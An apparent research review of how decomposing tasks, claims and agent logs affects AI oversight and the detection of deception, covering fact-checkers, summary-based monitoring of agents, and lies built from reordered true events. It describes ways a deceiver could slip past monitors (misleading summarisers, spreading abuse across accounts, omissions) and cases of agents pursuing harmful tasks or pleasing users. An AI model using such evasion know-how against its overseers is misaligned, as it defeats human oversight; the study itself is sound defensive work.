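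Dai thinks the judgement needed for oversight is implicit in the same way. It includes working out what a request really means and what the person making it would object to. People with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice when a sentence is ambiguous, so judges who see only small pieces would take things too literally. In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into the user's bank without knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, which a reasonably capable system could probably avoid, and that the priority is to prevent systems from resisting correction.

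Dai's point seems especially serious for detecting deception. In the wet floor version of the robot report, someone who has worked in warehouses might feel that something is missing before they can say what. It is hard to see how an overseer could divide that feeling into two-word questions.

Christiano's answer to the general problem is that the system can get the missing knowledge from outside, for example by consulting human experts. Dai replied that the experts would then face the same dilemma, because large pieces of the task might corrupt them and they can't use what they know if they see only small pieces.

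### Answering subquestions in fresh contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), tested a milder form of splitting, in which each piece is a whole question. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model related to Claude 1.3. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, the model could ask when each band formed and compare the dates. In one method, it wrote and answered its subquestions in a single context, where it could see everything. In factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without the original question. The researchers compared both methods with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

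They then added a misleading hint, in which the user said that they thought a particular wrong answer was correct.

| Method | Accuracy without the hint | Fall in accuracy with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in a single context | 85.6% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions in fresh contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 points |

The protection came from answering subquestions in fresh contexts, where the model couldn't see the hint unless a subquestion repeated it. Asking subquestions gave no protection by itself, since the model that answered them in a single context followed the hint most. Fresh contexts gave incomplete protection, probably because the model still saw the original question when it wrote the subquestions and when it combined the answers.

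Compared with step-by-step reasoning, the fresh contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on ordinary questions but raised it by 7.9 points, from 64.7% to 72.6%, on questions with a misleading hint. They would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 35% of questions had such a hint, which suits an overseer who expects manipulation better than one who mostly receives honest work. The benefit also depended on the kind of bias. When the researchers instead made "A" the right answer in every worked example, accuracy changed by no more than 3 points under any of the three methods.

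Radhakrishnan and colleagues were mainly interested in faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. When they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 9.6% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 33.6% with fresh contexts. They took the higher rate as a sign that the model was relying more on what it had written, which would make the writing more useful to an overseer. Greater reliance also makes an error in one part more likely to affect the final answer.

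Later work gives reasons not to treat these results as current. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions whether this kind of test measures faithfulness or only accuracy. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites the 2023 result alongside research showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor, because it leaves important factors out of its reasoning. The effect of reasoning may also have changed. In 2023 the hint did more damage when the model reasoned step by step (21.3 points) than when it answered directly after seeing some examples (16.6 points). *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models less likely to go along with a user's suggestion, but also masks it when they do.

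Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran one more test, in which users stated an opinion when introducing themselves and then asked a related question. A model that ignored the opinion would have disagreed with it about half the time. The model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with step-by-step reasoning and in 14.7% with fresh contexts. The researchers did not count the higher rate as a success, because the model was openly trying to please the user and probably did so less often only because its subquestions left out the user's opinion. The model should have ignored that opinion anyway, but a badly worded subquestion can just as easily leave out a date that a judge needs.

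## The view that context can be handed back with the pieces

On a third view, splitting a task does harm only when the pieces lose their context. Both earlier views assume that a piece reaches its judge with little information about the rest of the work, but an overseer can rewrite each piece to include the context its judge needs, or have a model summarise the pieces and then judge the summaries together. Developers of fact-checking programs have mostly tried rewriting, while Anthropic has used summaries to monitor AI agents.

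### Enough context, but no more

Suppose an AI model writes a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." A judge who sees only this sentence can't tell who "she" is. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" may not be enough, because a document about someone else with the same name could seem to confirm the claim.

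Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use this example to argue that a claim can be too atomic. They think decontextualisation should preserve a claim's meaning and add as little as possible. More exactly, the best rewrite is the one that the most documents fully support, among those that preserve the meaning. Describing Jansson as "the Swedish footballer born on 6 May 1957 who played for Hammarby IF" identifies her beyond doubt, but a document then has to confirm her date of birth as well, and few documents about her mention it. A true claim could therefore fail because of a detail that wasn't in the original sentence.

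In their method, a language model first identifies the subject of the claim, recalls whether several people share the name, and chooses a kind of detail that would tell them apart, such as occupation or birth year. It then finds that detail in the text and inserts it into the claim. For example, "Jansson" becomes "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

To measure the harm from adding too much context, Gunjal and Durrett started with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and rewrote them with two simpler methods. They then had a model write articles that supported everything in an answer except one detail. If a rewritten claim included that detail, the judge would reject it even though the article supported its main point. They checked the cases by hand and found this problem in 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a looser one.

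They measured the harm from adding too little context on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched a human's and any supporting document was about the right person. Accuracy rose from 68.7% for claims without added context to 74.7% with their method. The looser prompt did slightly better, at 76.2%, but in a hand-checked sample of 25 claims, 56% of its rewrites contained surplus information, compared with 24% for their method. An overseer looking for deception would care most about the claims that the evidence didn't support. The judge was right about 22.4% of these without added context and 38.8% after rewriting, so it still got most of them wrong.

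*From Articles to Premises* (2026) still follows the rule of adding as little as possible when it turns the evidence in professional fact-checks into reusable statements. *DecMetrics* (2025) is more sceptical about replacing "he" with a name. A fact-checking program can often work out who is meant from the documents it retrieves, so inserting the name may not help, and mistakes in the rewriting may make the verdicts worse.

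### Showing what was added

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, object that Gunjal and Durrett's method forces the model to resolve every ambiguity, partly from memory instead of from the text. Their own system, Claimify, first discards anything that can't be checked, such as opinions. It then looks for words or grammar with more than one possible meaning, and checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on the right one, given the question and the surrounding sentences. If they wouldn't, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and usually puts whatever it inferred from the context in brackets.

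For the sentence about the medal, Claimify might return "Ann Jansson [a Swedish footballer] was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." The brackets show the judge which words the decomposer added. If the biography had mentioned two women without making clear which one won the medal, Claimify should return no claim at all. This could help a deceiver, because Claimify drops the whole sentence even if other parts of it are clear. An overseer would need to check the dropped sentences rather than skip them.

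Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a test of whether a claim has enough context, which is whether supplying the missing context would change the verdict. One of their examples is the claim that John Smith supports government regulations, which seems complete but comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. Without that context, a fact-checker might find Smith opposing the regulation of AI and wrongly mark the claim false. Another claim says that "the court" stopped the Florida recount and helped Bush become president. It doesn't need to say which court, because only one fits.

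They therefore produced a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on each version separately, and compared the results. By their criteria, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had a good result, compared with about 78% for three other methods. When they repeated the test with a different search engine, Claimify's lead over the best of the three could have been due to chance. Even with Claimify, the extra context changed the verdict on 11.5% of claims.

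In this test, the extra context could come only from the five sentences before the claim, so it left out any later sentences that might expose a deception. In the robot report with the two April dates, for example, the company mentions the new software after it describes the trials.

### Attaching conditions to a basic fact

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps the context but stores it separately from the main claim. It turns a simple fact into a triple of subject, relation and object. If the fact holds only under certain conditions, it attaches them as qualifiers. For example, it splits "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" into the triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The judge sees all three parts together and marks which are wrong. Each part counts as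 one unit, so if only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three. VeriScore, an earlier system that keeps the whole sentence as one claim, would give it zero.

The sentence about the medal becomes (Ann Jansson, was a medallist at, European Athletics Championships), with 1986 as a qualifier. Jansson's occupation is a general property that doesn't place a condition on the medal, so the system's rules make it a separate fact. The judge checking the medal claim could then confuse her with her namesake again. The system sometimes attaches such descriptions anyway, which Liu and colleagues accept as long as the meaning stays clear.

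They tested the system on 157 biographies in which people had labelled each fact. On average, its score differed from the human score by 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. When they gave each fact a single verdict, qualifiers included, the difference rose to 0.092. The improvement therefore seems to come more from partial credit than from the context. Partial credit is useful for measuring how accurate a text is overall. It is less useful against a deceiver, who may need only one false date, because averaging makes a single error harder to notice.

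| Method | What the judge of the medal might see | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and Durrett | "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, was a medallist…" | Correct verdicts rose from 68.7% to 74.7% |
| Metropolitansky and Larson | "Ann Jansson [a Swedish footballer] was a medallist…", or nothing | Good results on 80.6% of claims, against about 78% for other methods |
| Liu and colleagues | A triple for the medal, with the year attached | Average error of 0.082, against 0.090 for VeriScore |

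The three gains measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All are modest, and none comes from a test on texts written to deceive.

The methods also share a limit. Each is meant to preserve what a sentence means, but a reader can draw a false conclusion from a clear sentence. In the robot report with the two dates, a careful rewrite might say that the robot stopped in time in all 200 emergency-stop trials in March. That claim is true and can be understood on its own. Catching the deception requires checking the order of events, which rewriting sentences one at a time doesn't do.

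### Summarising upwards

Summaries can bring the pieces back together. The system that Sumers and colleagues describe summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. The first step records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. The second produces a report on the user's various activities and the harm they might cause, with citations to representative interactions. The model also assigns the usage a harm level, which helps determine whether a person looks at the report. If that person agrees that the report suggests a violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others.

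The click farm shows why the second step matters. A summary that a user asked Claude to open a page and click a button, and that Claude did so, would look harmless on its own. Three hundred such summaries, all about the same advertisement and none mentioning a bug or a test result, would look much more like fraud than website testing.

The summaries also helped with harms that nobody had listed. Sumers and colleagues told the model to flag anything clearly harmful, even if their description of harms didn't cover it. The system then flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the description hadn't mentioned.

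Sumers and colleagues' main evidence for their method's accuracy covers only the first step. Human raters approved nearly all the summaries, but they compared each one with a single interaction. A rater who sees one click can't know that the advertisement's name will matter when 299 other clicks turn up. Sumers and colleagues found the combined reports highly reliable in practice, but acknowledge that the quality of these reports is harder to measure. Their usual procedure also groups interactions by user, so a click farm that spread its work over 300 accounts could avoid showing a pattern in any one report. Anthropic's separate system, Clio, looks for patterns across users.

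### Testing the summaries

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* tested summaries of this kind on CUAHarm, a benchmark that includes 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. The paper's first version reported a gain of at most 4%, and its September 2025 revision reported up to 13%.

The main difference was the models. In the first version, the researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to monitor agents that ran on the same model. Without summaries, the monitor detected 75.0% of the harmful tasks, and summaries raised this by 3.9 percentage points. The revision added Claude 4 Sonnet as both monitor and agent, and the newer model benefited more from summaries. A better model may write better summaries, make better use of them, or both. But with only 52 tasks, a gain of 3.9 points is two more tasks detected, and a gain of 13 points is about seven more.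 Each agent also attempted each task only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

We can infer little about click farms from either figure. In these tests, an agent received one harmful instruction and normally had 15 steps to carry it out, whereas Anthropic designed its method to find harm across hundreds of separate interactions. The first version also measured success only on harmful tasks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

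The same experiments also tested giving context back by showing the monitor the agent's written reasoning along with its commands. One agent had instructions to secretly copy a user's pictures so that someone could steal them later. The monitor classified this as ordinary file management when it saw only the commands, but flagged the task when it also saw the agent's reasoning, which included the word "stealthily". For agents running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, adding the reasoning raised detection by 8 to 12 points, depending on the monitor.

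The extra context sometimes seemed to make detection worse. In one task, the agent had to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. The monitor flagged the commands when given them alone, but classified them as a legitimate stress test when the reasoning was included. In one of the paper's tables, including the reasoning lowers detection by 2 to 10 points for agents running on Mistral Large 2. But another table swaps that model's results with those of Llama 3.3, so the drop may be a labelling mistake.

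### When the added context is wrong

Whoever writes the added context can make mistakes. In Gunjal and Durrett's biographies, every method did worst where the text switched from one person to another with the same name. There, with an older model doing the rewriting, the simpler methods did worse than adding no context. Gunjal and Durrett's own method did better, and rewriting did much better still when the model received correct descriptions of the people from Wikipedia. Rewriting can therefore help there, but only if the writer knows that the text has mixed up two people. VeriScore's claims were the most likely of the three systems' to make sense when read alone, but when Liu and colleagues inspected its output, they found that it sometimes achieved this by adding information that wasn't in the source.

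A deceiver can also mislead the summariser. Suppose the click farm's operator begins every request by saying that they are testing a website. If the summariser believes this, it will write "website testing" in 300 summaries, and the model that reads them will seem to have 300 pieces of evidence for an innocent explanation, when they all come from one operator who is lying.

Sumers and colleagues keep the summariser's exact instructions secret, which makes it harder to attack, and their citations let a reviewer compare the report with the original interactions. But the reviewer does this only after the report has raised suspicion, and a report that presented the operator's story as true would probably not raise any. To find such cases, an overseer would also have to inspect a random sample of the users whose reports looked harmless, which takes time and raises privacy concerns.

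### Details that nobody knew would matter

Even an honest and careful summariser has to leave things out before anyone knows what will matter. *KVMem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for AI agents, makes the general point that two different histories can produce the same summary, because a summary is shorter than the original. Someone who has only the summary then can't tell which history took place, even if one was honest and the other deceptive. A longer summary makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

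According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summaries tend to keep broad generalisations and to lose exact numbers, exceptions to rules and unusual cases first. An overseer looking for deception needs those details. An overseer who reads a short summary of the robot company's full test log might learn that the robot nearly always stopped in time, but not that all 12 failures happened on a wet floor.

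Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured such losses in the summaries AI agents write for themselves when they run out of room for their earlier work. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out about one of the rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An overseer who checked only the quality of the work might not notice these losses, since summarising more often made little difference to task scores for the two models with the most room for earlier work.

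One reply is to keep the originals available. Salle and colleagues tried saving the agent's full history in a file and telling the agent where to find it. This didn't improve task scores, perhaps because an agent that has forgotten something has no reason to look for it.

Linking each piece of evidence to its source has worked better. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions by purpose and connects related groups, but keeps the original text of each action and a record of where it came from. Fixed rules do the sorting, so no model decides what to leave out at that stage. One test used real coding sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The monitor saw only what happened before the objection and had to identify the decision that prompted it. Seven of eight models scored higher with the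 organised evidence than with the original record. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score was only 0.52, but the results suggest that a real judge can do better with well-organised evidence than with the full unsorted record.

A judge can also fetch context for itself. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave a model a list of possible harms and let it inspect the files and other data that an agent had changed. They combined its findings with those of a judge that read only the record of what the agent did and said. In two test environments, the pair found 94% of confirmed harms, while the record-only judge found 53%. In a third environment, the figures were 77% and 67%. Adding a second judge's findings can never reduce the number of harms found, but it can increase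 false alarms, so these figures alone don't show whether the pair is better overall. They do show how much evidence lay outside the record, which no summary of the record could have included.

### More context, more to be swayed by

Anything an overseer hands back to a judge could also manipulate the judge. Gunjal and Durrett's method roughly doubled the average length of a claim, from 7.6 words to 15. On the scale Saunders worked out for Christiano's proposal, 7.6 words of typical English allow roughly 10⁶ possible inputs, and 15 words allow roughly 10¹². Christiano felt safe with 10⁸. By these crude estimates, the added description moves a typical claim from below that level to above it. A judge that can look through an agent's files has no such limit on what it reads, and may read whatever an attacker has left there.

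Added context can mislead a judge even when it is accurate and well meant. *ContextClaim* (2026) gave models background from Wikipedia to help them decide whether a statement was checkable. For one model, Llama 3, the background corrected about as many answers as it spoiled. In most of the new mistakes, the model called a statement checkable when it wasn't. This often happened with opinions about real people and organisations, because the facts about them made the opinions look factual too.

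An overseer can reduce the risk by restricting the form of the added context. The shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues described received only numbers from each review. A judge could similarly receive a date, a count or a choice from a fixed list along with each claim, rather than text that could contain arguments meant to persuade it. In the second robot report, attaching the date of the latest software change to the sentence about the March trials would reveal the problem. But the decomposer would have to read the whole report to attach the date, and the report could still mislead it.

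## Can a text deceive when every sentence in it is true?

True sentences can deceive when their order suggests something false. Suppose these five events took place at a warehouse, in this order:

1. The company installed new software on its robot.
2. The robot knocked over a shelf.
3. Dana, a warehouse worker, reported the robot to the safety regulator.
4. The company dismissed Dana.
5. The regulator opened an investigation.

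The company then publishes an account that swaps the third and fourth events: "The company dismissed Dana. Dana reported the robot to the safety regulator." Both sentences are true, but Dana now looks like a former employee taking revenge, when in fact she lost her job after raising a safety problem.

### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the method that many claim-by-claim fact-checkers still follow. They wanted to measure the accuracy of AI-written biographies. A yes-or-no verdict on each sentence told them little, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it didn't. Their method, also called FActScore, splits a biography into atomic claims, checks each one against Wikipedia, and reports the share that Wikipedia supports:

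FActScore = number of supported claims ÷ number of claims

By this measure, ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58%.

This score doesn't depend on the order of events. A rearranged text contains the same claims as the original, and the judge compares each claim with the same source, so the verdicts and their total stay the same. Both accounts of Dana's dismissal score five out of five. As with the three-bit files, neither a more skilful judge nor an aggregator that received only the verdicts could tell the two accounts apart.

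The argument doesn't apply to a text that states the order of events. If the company wrote that Dana reported the robot "after losing her job", the decomposer could extract that as a claim, and a judge with the company's records would reject it. A careful deceiver would leave those words out and let readers infer the order. Min and colleagues warn that their score may not suit writing that contains intentional or implicit deception. They built it to measure ordinary inaccuracy, which this argument doesn't address.

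### Lies made of true events

In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested this weakness with a benchmark called MontageLie. The name comes from film editing, where reordering scenes can change their meaning. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then breaks up with him and goes out with John. The rearranged version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence.

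The researchers began with 1,303 source texts, 637 from books and 666 from transcripts of TV series. The sources averaged about 4,200 words, and each came with a summary of about 260 words. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini, listed the events in each summary in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary one event at a time. At each step, the researchers told it that the new event had happened after everything already in the text and that it should not add linking phrases such as "next". When they gave the model the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep to the new order.

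The amount of shuffling is the share of all pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. A story with n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the warehouse story has 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10. Swapping Dana's report and her dismissal puts one pair in the wrong order, which gives a shuffle of 1/10, or 0.1. MontageLie has four levels of difficulty, and less shuffling makes a lie harder to detect:

| Level | Range of shuffle | Example with five events | Pairs in the wrong order |
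|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 5, 4, 2, 3, 1 | 9 of 10 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 4, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3 of 10 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 | 1 of 10 |

The measure shows how far a text departs from the true order, not how badly it misleads. Swapping the last two events in the warehouse story would also give 0.1, but would change the story much less than the swap that makes Dana look vengeful. A real deceiver would choose the most damaging swap, but the program picked its shuffles at random within each level, so some of the extreme lies may hardly mislead anyone.

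Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 200 of the lies. Depending on the level, they judged that the meaning had changed in 96% to 100% of them, that the events were intact in 98% to 100%, and that the text read smoothly in 94% to 98%. They did not measure whether someone who read only the rearranged summary would form a false belief about what caused what.

The benchmark also pairs every summary, true or false, with a paraphrase that tells the same story in another way, for example with a flashback. Honest writers often tell events out of order, and a checker should not mark them down for it. The two people checked 200 paraphrases and found nearly all of them faithful. The fact-checking methods gave the paraphrases about the same scores as the originals.

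### What splitting lost

Zheng and colleagues ran two kinds of check using the same model, gpt-4o-mini. With FActScore, which checks one claim at a time, the AUROC was 50.45%, no better than guessing. When the model read the whole summary alongside the source, the AUROC was 64.23%. Splitting lost the signal completely, as expected from the argument about counting, but reading the whole summary recovered only about 14 of the 50 points between guessing and perfect detection. The whole-summary AUROC also fell from 68.77% on the easy lies to 58.57% on the extreme ones.

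The instructions probably limited the whole-text judge's performance. The judge had to rate a summary's consistency with the source from 1 to 5, and the instructions described a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source supports. A rearranged summary arguably meets that description, and the judge had no instruction to check the order of events. A five-point scale also produces many ties.

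The model's ability mattered too. Among Qwen3 models that judged whole texts, the AUROC rose from 50.90% for the smallest to 63.49% for the largest. The two smallest Llama models did no better than guessing, although they judged the same texts as the others.

Some of the 14 points may have nothing to do with order. Zheng and colleagues also tried ROUGE-1, which counts the words two texts share, regardless of their order. It reached 53.96%, so the true and rearranged summaries must have differed in wording, perhaps because a model had rewritten the rearranged ones. AlignScore, which checks one sentence at a time, reached 56.63%, and much of its small lead over guessing might come from the same differences.

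### Checking the order separately

Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, adds a check on the order of events. A decomposer first separates claims about events, such as "Dana reported the robot", from descriptive claims, such as "the warehouse has two floors". A second component checks every claim against the source. A third, the sorter, takes the events that passed and arranges them chronologically twice, once according to the source and once according to the text being checked. Because the sorter orders events by when they happened rather than where they appear in the text, an honest flashback should not lower the score.

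The final score is:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that describe events, S_E is the share of event claims that the source supports, and S_D is the share of descriptive claims that the source supports. S_EO is 1 minus the shuffle between the sorter's two lists.

In the company's account of Dana's dismissal, all five claims describe events, and the source supports all of them. One pair of events is in the wrong order, so the score is 1 × 1 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If the account also contained five true descriptive claims, α would be 0.5 and the score would rise to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. An honest account that got one of the five events wrong would score 0.8. The formula therefore penalizes a small mistake more than a swap that reverses who wronged whom.

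| Method, using gpt-4o-mini | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85% | 51.06% | 50.24% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
| Reading the whole text | 68.77% | 66.39% | 63.17% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| DoveScore | 69.06% | 68.27% | 65.80% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

DoveScore averages 14.8 points higher than FActScore, so a checker can split a text and still recover much of what splitting usually loses. DoveScore does this by having one component read the whole text to answer a single narrow question. Its lead over ordinary whole-text reading is only about one point, which could be chance, and it did slightly worse on the extreme lies. Zheng and colleagues think the sorter is the component most in need of further work.

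This kind of checker detects only deception about the order of events. The robot report with the two April dates lists its events in the order they happened, so DoveScore would give it a perfect score.

### Other relations between claims

Some misleading texts state a false relation between true claims. *LoReFact* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the statement that Mars rotates more slowly than Earth because it has less mass. Mars does have less mass and rotate more slowly, but the mass is not the reason. A claim-by-claim checker extracts the two true claims and drops the "because".

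Xie and colleagues built a dataset of 1,080 AI-written texts full of such errors. Three existing checkers gave these texts average scores of 89% to 93%. Xie and colleagues' own system also looks for the relation that a sentence states, searches for evidence, and has five models vote on whether the relation holds. It gave the texts an average score of 59%. It detected 80% of the stated relations, while the other checkers each detected at most about 3%. On 50 real political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it detected 94% and the others between 22% and 52%.

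Noticing a relation is easier than judging it. When the system identified the type of relation correctly, it was right about whether the relation held 74% of the time. But 78% of the relations in the dataset are false, so a checker that always answered "false" would probably have done about as well. The system also missed relations that a text only implied. For example, it found none in a sentence that mentioned coral bleaching and then, after "meanwhile", a fall in the number of reef fish. MontageLie's texts also rely on implied relations, so this approach would probably miss many of them.

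*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares relations more directly. It looks for events that appear in both the claim and the evidence, then checks whether the relation between those events is the same in both, such as one event causing or preventing another.

*FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) also models relations, but it connects claims to evidence and pieces of evidence to each other. In one example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it more strongly, so the claim has a 32% probability of being true. A third passage then contradicts the second, and the probability rises to 59%. This is useful when sources disagree. But FactReasoner doesn't link claims directly to each other or record the order of events, and its main score is still a share of supported claims. Given the same evidence, it would score both accounts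 of Dana's dismissal the same.

### Tests on newer models

The MontageLie results come from small models, and newer ones would probably do better when given the source. But research from 2026 suggests that stronger models still draw false conclusions from true material when they have no source to compare it with.

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of social media posts about six news events. Each post was true, but the researchers chose and arranged the posts to suggest a rumour that no single post established. For example, some posts placed the police officer Ahmed Merabet at the scene when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and a later one reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. On average,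 commercial models accepted 74.4% of the rumours and models with publicly available weights accepted 70.3%. Rumours can turn out to be true, so these figures measure how often the models accepted a claim without enough evidence, not how often they believed something false.

Adding a reviewer helped only a little. The reviewer, a model that saw the same posts and five earlier models' reports on them, still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours. The reports may have made the conclusion look better supported than it was, since all five drew on the same posts.

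Looking at the posts one at a time helped more. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the conclusion. If the posts strongly suggest the conclusion but none of them establishes it, the monitor warns the model. This raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Checking each post separately helped because it showed that the models had supplied the crucial step themselves.

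The monitor is also likely to raise many false alarms, because people often have good reason to combine evidence from several places. When the researchers arranged posts in the same way around claims that weren't rumours, only 38.8% of the sets contained a post that established the claim directly, compared with 6.3% for rumours. The monitor was also given the conclusion to test, whereas an overseer who reads a company's report has to work out what false belief it might create.

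Models released in 2026 have a similar weakness with pictures. Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualMontage* that six commercial models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, accepted false claims 61.93% of the time on average after seeing selected authentic images with accurate captions. When the models saw frames from the full video, they accepted the claims 7.61% of the time with the frames in order and 7.92% with the frames shuffled. Random shuffling made almost no difference, and the choice of what to show and leave out probably mattered a great deal.

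Seeing the whole work also doesn't guarantee that a judge will look for the right thing. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark of misleading videos, includes a re-edited version of a favourable review of a plant food and an app. The new version moves later footage of healthy plants to the beginning, so the products seem to have ruined them. Models that examined videos like this often analysed logos, subtitles or small visual oddities in detail but missed the false story created by the editing.

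### Preserving truth and preserving what is implied

Splitting a text into separate claims preserves its truth if the claims are all true exactly when the text is. Preserving what the text implies is a separate requirement, met if someone who read the claims would draw the same conclusions as someone who read the text. Philosophers call something a speaker conveys without stating it an implicature.

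*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with a sentence saying that a man had a fight with his partner and decided to break up with her. Most readers take this to mean that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. If he decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading even though both of its claims are true. Recording that an "and" joins the claims doesn't capture the implied order, because in logic "A and B" means the same as "B and A".

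Order is only one way to create a false implication. If tariffs on France will rise by 10%, then it is also true that tariffs on either France or some other European countries will rise by 10%. A checker based on formal logic would approve the second statement, but readers would take it to mean that other countries might face the increase, when there is no evidence of that.

*SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) surveys formal methods for fact-checking, which are techniques that produce a result another program can check, such as a proof. Kekatos and colleagues warn that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the text implies. In the 121 works they cover, they found no accepted test of whether splitting a claim into atoms preserves even its truth. A careless split can easily turn a true claim such as "the robot stopped in every trial on a dry floor" into "the robot stopped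 in every trial", which is false if the robot failed to stop on a wet floor. Rewriting claims to keep their context is meant to prevent such errors.

Kekatos and colleagues describe the same problem in authentic material placed in a false context, such as a real photograph from a different event or a quotation without the sentence that qualified it. Inspecting the photograph or the quoted words alone won't reveal anything wrong, because nobody has altered them. They argue that a guarantee against this kind of manipulation would have to cover the relation between the claim, the evidence and the context.

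Chan and colleagues propose claim expansion as a remedy. A model first lists the further conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, and the checker then tests those along with the claim itself. Applied to a whole text, this would let a judge check each implication as a separate claim. For the company's account of Dana's dismissal, the list might include "Dana reported the robot after the company dismissed her", which the company's records would contradict. For the robot report with the two April dates, it might include "the robot's current software has passed the emergency-stop test", which the test log would not support. Claim expansion could catch the deception that DoveScore's check on order would miss.

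Chan and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and it has some difficulties. The model might list conclusions that no sensible reader would draw, so an honest text would lose marks for something its author never implied. Chan and colleagues also suggest scoring a claim by the share of its implications that the evidence supports, so one damaging implication among ten harmless ones would barely lower the score.

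The model that writes the list also has to read the sentences together and be able to make the same mistake as a human reader. Chan and colleagues therefore argue against training it to reason strictly by formal logic. The models that accepted about 70% of the rumours in the social media experiment were poor judges of the evidence, but that tendency might make them good at predicting what a text will lead people to believe. A separate judge would then have to check each prediction against the source.

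## Can a checker notice what a text leaves out?

A judge who reads the whole account of Dana's dismissal might notice that its events are in the wrong order. An omission is harder to catch because the missing fact is in neither the parts nor the whole. In the wet floor version of the robot report, the company left out the trials that went badly. An honest company that had run only the other 200 trials could have published the same words. The total variation distance between the two reports is therefore 0 even for a judge who reads everything, so an overseer gains nothing by refusing to split the task.

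To catch the omission, a checker needs information from outside the text and a reason to look for it. The test log contains the information, but a judge who opens it only to confirm that the robot stopped 200 times out of 200 may find those trials, approve the sentence and never read the wet-floor results.

### Half-truths

Researchers call such a statement a half-truth. In *Beware of deception*, Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023) define it as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. Their example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which didn't mention that the government would provide them. They trained a model to sort political claims into true, half-true and false, and it reached an F1 of 82%. But with each claim, the model also received one or two sentences from professional fact-checkers'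 explanation of their verdict, so it only had to recognise omissions that the fact-checkers had already found.

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits "critical hidden evidence", which is information that would significantly change how plausible the claim's implied conclusion is.

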